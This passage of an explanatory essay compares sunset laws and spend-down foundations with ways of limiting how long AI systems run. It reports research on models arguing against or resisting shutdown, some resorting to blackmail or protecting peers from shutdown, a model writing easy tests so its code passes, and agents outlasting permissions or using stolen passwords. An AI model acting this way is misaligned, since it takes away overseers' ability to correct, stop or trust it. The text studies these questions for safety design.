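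*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that a lasting tendency toward self-preservation is at least possible. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, in conversations of up to eight turns. The trained models argued against shutdown in these scenarios too. In one conversation that a separate judging model scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its continued operation but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

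These models learned to cite losses such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. O'Connor similarly defended his foundation by pointing to its experience and talent. These reasons all make survival sound like a means to other goals, but the researchers had trained the models to value their own operation directly. A model's stated reasons for continuing are therefore a poor guide to whether survival is its final goal or an instrumental one.

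Migliarini and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B showed less self-preservation when its reasoning was switched on. It reversed its recommendation in 41.6 percent of cases with reasoning on, compared with 85.6 percent with it off. If models work out for themselves that survival is useful, more reasoning should have the opposite effect. The result therefore counts against careful instrumental planning as the cause of those reversals, and fits a habit that reasoning partly corrects. The drop may also reflect recognition of the test, because telling a related reasoning model that it was being evaluated cut its reversal rate by 13.5 percentage points.

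Some models may have learned survival as a final goal. The best evidence is that some resorted to blackmail even when they had not been assigned a goal. But models with a strong final goal of survival should also have resisted shutdown at least sometimes after finishing the maths, and none did in 2,000 runs. The two results mostly describe different models, however, since only one model in the maths test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also among those that resorted to blackmail most often.

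### The experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would independently vary whether the task is finished, whether the agent learns of a coming shutdown, and whether a capable replacement with the same goals is ready to take over. This makes eight conditions, and the explanations predict different patterns in the four that include a shutdown.

| Explanation | Unfinished, no replacement | Unfinished, good replacement | Finished, with or without a replacement |
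|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to complete the task | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| A final goal of continuing | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Treating the shutdown as a puzzle | Resists if the setting looks like a game | The same | The same |
| Imitating stories about AI | Resists if the scenario resembles one | The same | The same |

Because of the last two rows, the researchers would also need to repeat the experiment in plain and dramatic settings. The agent would need clear evidence that its task was finished, or it might continue only to check its work. It would also need a permitted way to ask for a delay or a new assignment, because otherwise an obedient agent that wanted to continue would look the same as one that didn't care.

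The four conditions without a shutdown would serve as a baseline. An agent that has finished its task and is told nothing about a shutdown might stop, wait or look for another job. If agents looked for another job more often when a shutdown was coming, that would be the closest parallel yet to O'Connor's search for a cause to replace polio.

No published study appears to have tested every combination of the three factors. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compared unfinished with finished work, but mentioned a replacement only in the unfinished case. Anthropic varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, but never let the model finish a task. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* asked four models to make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without another agent present, and about the other agent's shutdown.

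Running the full set would be cheap by the standards of AI research. Testing ten models with 300 runs in each of the eight conditions would take 24,000 runs. If a model never resisted in one of the conditions, its true rate of resistance there could be estimated at below about 1 percent.

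## Sunset clauses, and limits set in advance for AI systems

Legislators and donors can set an organization's closing date in advance instead of relying on it to close when its work is done. A sunset clause does this for a public agency, so its supporters have to pass a law to keep it, rather than its critics having to pass one to end it.

A sunset date makes a large difference because stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. McNeely (1994), in *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, explains that agencies and their lobbyists can normally block unwelcome proposals in committee. When a sunset date is near, blocking the bill to renew an agency would close it.

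### How the idea reached Texas

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that the government should abolish every agency within ten years of creating it. He thought industries would otherwise capture their regulators. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" and do nothing about it (quoted in McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*).

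The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. He wanted legislators to rewrite vague laws after ten years of experience with them, and later complained that reformers had turned his idea into a way to shrink government. The citizens' group Common Cause took up the idea in Colorado, which passed the first state sunset law in 1976. According to *Sunset Laws*, a 1977 account, each agency had to show at a public hearing that the public still needed it. By 1982, 36 states had some kind of sunset law. The US Senate voted 87 to 1 in 1978 for a version covering most federal programmes, but it never became law.

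Texas passed its sunset law in 1977. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has ten legislators and two members of the public, and its staff start each review of an agency by asking whether the state still needs it. The legislature can then pass a bill to continue the agency, usually for 12 years. If it doesn't, the agency has up to a year to finish its business.

In 2025 the legislature declined to pass either of two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, so the commission ended on 1 September. The lottery continued under another law, which moved it to the Department of Licensing and Regulation and gave it its own end date in 2029.

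### What the reviews ended

Texas has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes since 1977, abolishing 42 and consolidating 54, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). In 2001 the commission reported 44 abolished and 11 consolidated. A running total can't fall, so the commission has presumably reclassified some abolished agencies as consolidated.

*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) surveyed all 35 states that then had sunset laws for Common Cause, which had promoted the laws. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected recent reviews from 11 states.

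| Count | Reviews | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stephens, 35 states, 1976–81 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
| McNeely, nationwide, 1976–89 | Not given | About 13% |
| Baugus and Bose, 11 states, 2005–14 | 505 | 21%, or 11% without Ohio |
| Texas, 1977–2025 | 603 | 7%, and another 9% consolidated |

Many of the bodies that ended were small or already inactive. Ohio, which reviews large numbers of minor boards and temporary committees, accounts for 79 of the 104 closures counted by Baugus and Bose. When Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980, it found that only one was functioning. The other 15 still existed on paper because nobody had repealed them, so closing them did not require overcoming anyone's wish to keep them open.

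If Texas reviews each agency every 12 years and abolishes 7 percent each time, the reviews add about 0.6 percentage points to an agency's yearly chance of being abolished. Counting consolidations as well raises the figure to about 1.4 points. The federal agencies Lewis studied closed at a rate of 3.8 percent a year without a general sunset law, although he counted many reorganizations as closures.

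We also learn little from a renewal about whether an agency has outlived its purpose, because these laws set agencies to expire after a fixed number of years, whether or not their work is done. For example, a medical licensing board still has doctors to license when it comes up for review after 12 years.

### Savings, costs and repeals

The Texas commission estimates that it has produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. In 2001 it claimed $42.50 per dollar, counting from 1982. The drop could mean that the early reviews found the easiest savings. But these are the commission's own estimates, and it has an interest in reporting large savings, since the legislature nearly abolished it in 1993.

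Comparisons between states give a less certain answer. In *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, Waller (2009) concluded that sunset programmes reduced state spending, mainly because legislators supervised agencies more closely rather than because they closed them. But Baugus and Bose quote a simpler comparison from the same dissertation, where the difference in spending was small enough to be due to chance. Waller's conclusion therefore depends on how well his fuller analysis accounted for other differences between the states.

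Jones and Quandt (2025) make a much larger claim, that adopting a sunset law was associated with a rise of about 27 percent in a state's real output per person within ten years. In the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt explains that a subset of states drives the largest estimates and that the effect is meaningfully smaller without the poorly matched states. An effect that large isn't believable for laws that mostly required reviews of small regulatory boards. The early adopters were more likely growing for other reasons.

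The Cicero Institute's *New Research* also promotes a more modest idea, that sunset laws bring a one-time gain from "cleaning house". This would help explain why some states lost interest. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. A study quoted by McMurtry attributed this to the cost and time of reviews, intense lobbying, low public participation and disappointment that so few agencies closed. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because reviews cost far more than they recovered, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). McMurtry counted at least 18 active laws in 2002, while Waller counted programmes in 30 states in 2009. Such counts vary partly because several states kept the reviews but dropped the automatic ending.

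Reviews take a lot of time, which pushes legislators toward routine renewal. In 1977 Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, less than a minute each. Other states saved time more sensibly. Tennessee allotted 6,000 staff hours to reviewing its mental health department and fewer than 50 to reviewing four farming boards together, and Colorado lengthened its review cycle from six years to ten.

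Lobbying is harder to fix. A third of the officials Stephens surveyed heard about sunset issues only from licensed professionals, and the most common reason legislators rejected a reviewer's advice was pressure from professional associations. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, argues that because sunset bills have to pass, interest groups can use them to make government bigger.

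Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators used sunset dates mainly to attract donations and favours. They found only weak signs of this, although they looked at the make-up of committees and not at the donations themselves. They instead explain sunset dates as a way for legislators to make a credible threat. A threat to cut off a whole department's budget is too drastic to believe, but legislators can credibly threaten to let one board expire. Texas once let its dental board expire when the board would not compromise. On this view, the law can work even if most agencies survive their reviews, because agencies improve to avoid closure. A third of the states in Stephens's survey had seen agencies improve before a review began.

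The threat of abolition is weaker when the public can't do without the agency. In 2009 the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and the legislature had to hold a special session to keep the department open, as the Texas Comptroller recounts. Some agencies face no threat at all. Of the 12 bodies Texas reviewed in 2024–25, nine were exempt from abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission.

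### Foundations that spend everything

Some donors enforce an end date with money instead of law. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, thought that perpetual endowments served the ideas of the dead. In 1928 he required his foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, to spend all its capital within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

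The Rosenwald Fund had helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the segregated South. Southern schools were still segregated and unequal when it closed, so its mission was far from complete. The March of Dimes, by contrast, continued after achieving its goal. An end date applies whether or not the work is finished, so a donor who chooses one accepts that it may come too soon.

Atlantic Philanthropies, founded by the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, decided in 2002 to spend its whole endowment. It made its last grants in 2016 and closed in 2020, after giving away about $8 billion. It used some of the final money to set up fellowship programmes at universities and other institutions, and these programmes have continued since it closed.

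Bill Gates announced in May 2025 that the Gates Foundation would close on 31 December 2045, after spending about $200 billion over the two decades. An earlier plan would have kept it open for some years after its founders' deaths. Gates still chairs the foundation, so he could presumably move the date again, though the commitment will become harder to reverse as the money runs out.

### What makes an end date hold

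A clear trigger for closing a charity prevents disputes like the one that kept the American Anti-Slavery Society open after 1865. A calendar date is the clearest trigger because supporters can't argue about whether it has arrived, as they can about whether the charity has met a need. However, the date may fall long before or after the work is finished.

Someone outside the organization should also decide on any extension. The Texas Lottery Commission could argue for its own renewal but had no vote on it, whereas O'Connor and his colleagues could choose their foundation's next mission. Even an outside decision-maker may weaken the rule. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process* (2025), once an advisory committee's first end date has passed, legislators can continue the committee indefinitely without setting a new end date.

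A closing date is much harder to ignore when the money has run out. A foundation that has spent its endowment can't quietly carry on, but a charity funded by small gifts can always appeal for more. A spending rule would therefore have restrained the March of Dimes less than it restrained Atlantic.

Finally, a sunset clause needs a plan for the staff and any continuing duties. Common Cause's original principles called for protecting displaced employees and an agency's outstanding obligations. Texas could let its Lottery Commission expire because another department could run the lottery. Without such a plan, the people who depend on the organization have good reason to demand an extension.

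### Deadlines inside an AI system's objective

A designer could give an AI system an objective that counts only results before a deadline, such as the number of parts a factory makes by Friday. After Friday, the system would have no reason to keep running, like an agent that is certain it has finished.

Developers already use deadlines in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful behaviour. They commonly divide training into episodes and count only the reward earned within each one. They do this mostly for convenience, and it doesn't guarantee that the finished system's goals will be limited to the current episode. This is another example of goal misgeneralization, because if every training episode ended on time, a system with the goal of doing well before the end could have earned the same rewards as one with the goal of doing well for as long as possible.

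Google DeepMind's Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested a much shorter deadline in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its later code would pass. Under MONA, the researchers rewarded each step separately, based on how useful an overseer judged it to be, so the model gained nothing by making its next step easier. The method is experimental, and it misses good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't understand.

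A deadline also gives the system no reason to consider what happens afterward. The factory system could skip all maintenance until Friday and leave the machines ruined on Monday. *After the sunset* (Fagan, 2013) shows that temporary laws can likewise have effects after they expire. For example, a company that builds a plant to qualify for a temporary tax break won't demolish it when the tax break ends.

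*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, proposes a way to limit an AI system's effects on the outside world. The system would work with a human operator in a sealed room, and the episode would end as soon as the operator opened the door. Since the system could not collect reward after that, it would gain nothing from influencing the outside world. The proposal remains theoretical, and a system that advises only people in sealed rooms would be much less useful than one with internet access.

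### Tasks that say when to stop

Stopping conditions are already common for AI agents. People who run them often limit the steps, time or money an agent may use, and the surrounding software ends the run at the limit. An agent can also stop when it meets a condition in its instructions, such as passing a set of tests.

If the agent judges whether it has met its stopping condition, it may stop too early, like the coding agents in *Multi-step SWE*, or never stop checking, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. A limit enforced by the software avoids both errors, but it may interrupt the agent partway through a task, such as moving a customer database. Designers can reduce this risk by warning the agent and reserving a few steps for it to clean up or hand over the work, much as Texas gives an abolished agency a year to finish its business.

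A limit set outside the agent can also be easy to extend. Someone whose coding agent has nearly finished at step 100 will probably allow it another 50 steps, and then perhaps another 50. Each extension may be sensible, but after several, the original limit no longer restrains the agent.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date on an agent's permissions works whether or not the agent would stop on its own. Software companies already use temporary credentials for automated programs. GitHub, a service for storing and testing code, gives each automated job an access token that stops working when the job ends. Amazon's cloud service issues temporary credentials that usually last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. An agent with only these credentials can't keep using the service after they expire, even if its process is still running.

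Many services renew credentials automatically, because work would otherwise stop every hour. This restores the default that expiry was meant to reverse, in which access continues until someone ends it. An agent may also have used its access to create a new account or schedule another program, and these can outlast the original permission. Nor does the expiry of an agent's own credentials stop it from using a password it has stolen from someone else.

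Expiry can apply to a whole product too. When an outside body has to certify a high-risk system, the European Union's AI Act limits the certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system. The provider must pass a new assessment to extend it. This resembles a sunset clause because an outsider makes the decision and the date is fixed. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no record of how often certifiers refuse.

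AI companies set retirement dates for their own models and can change those dates under pressure from customers, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o in 2025. A system that many businesses depended on would be even harder to retire, for the same reason that Texas could not let its transport department close. A good replacement would make retirement easier, as it does with an agency.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had resisted replacement in tests. This makes retirement less final for the model and easier to reverse, whereas a foundation that has spent its endowment can't reopen.

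### Agents that don't care how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent would prefer a productive hour to a wasted one, but it would have no preference between an hour and a day, however productive each was. An unfinished task would therefore give it no reason to resist shutdown.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between running for an hour and running for a day, a small bonus for the longer run would make it choose the day. An agent that lacks a preference would still lack one after the bonus, so a slightly better result from running longer would not give it a reason to prevent shutdown.

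In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a training method on simulated agents that collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The researchers reduced the reward each time an agent repeated a run length it had already chosen in the same series of runs. This encourages an agent with no memory of earlier runs to choose the length at random, while still collecting as many coins as it can in each run.

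As a simplified example, suppose that a perfect run earns 1 point and that each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses the long run earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44 points. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between long and short earns an expected 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857, or about 3.71. Always choosing the short run also earns about 3.44, so the training favours neither length.

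The agents learned to choose between the two run lengths nearly at random and to collect coins effectively in both. This is encouraging, but an agent on a grid has only a few moves, while a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing about staying alive. The model might learn to choose randomly in training exercises but keep a preference for longer runs that affects its behaviour elsewhere. No major AI company appears to have announced that it trains its products this way.

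The proposal could also make an agent worse at planning. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent would ignore how likely each run length was. It would then have no reason to give anything up to make a longer run more likely, but it might also spend its last hour on the first stage of a week-long project.

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs could still do harm while running. It would have no reason to prevent its own shutdown, but it might also have no reason to keep the off switch working. It could also start other programs that do care how long they run, or protect another agent from shutdown, as the models that Potter and her colleagues tested sometimes did.
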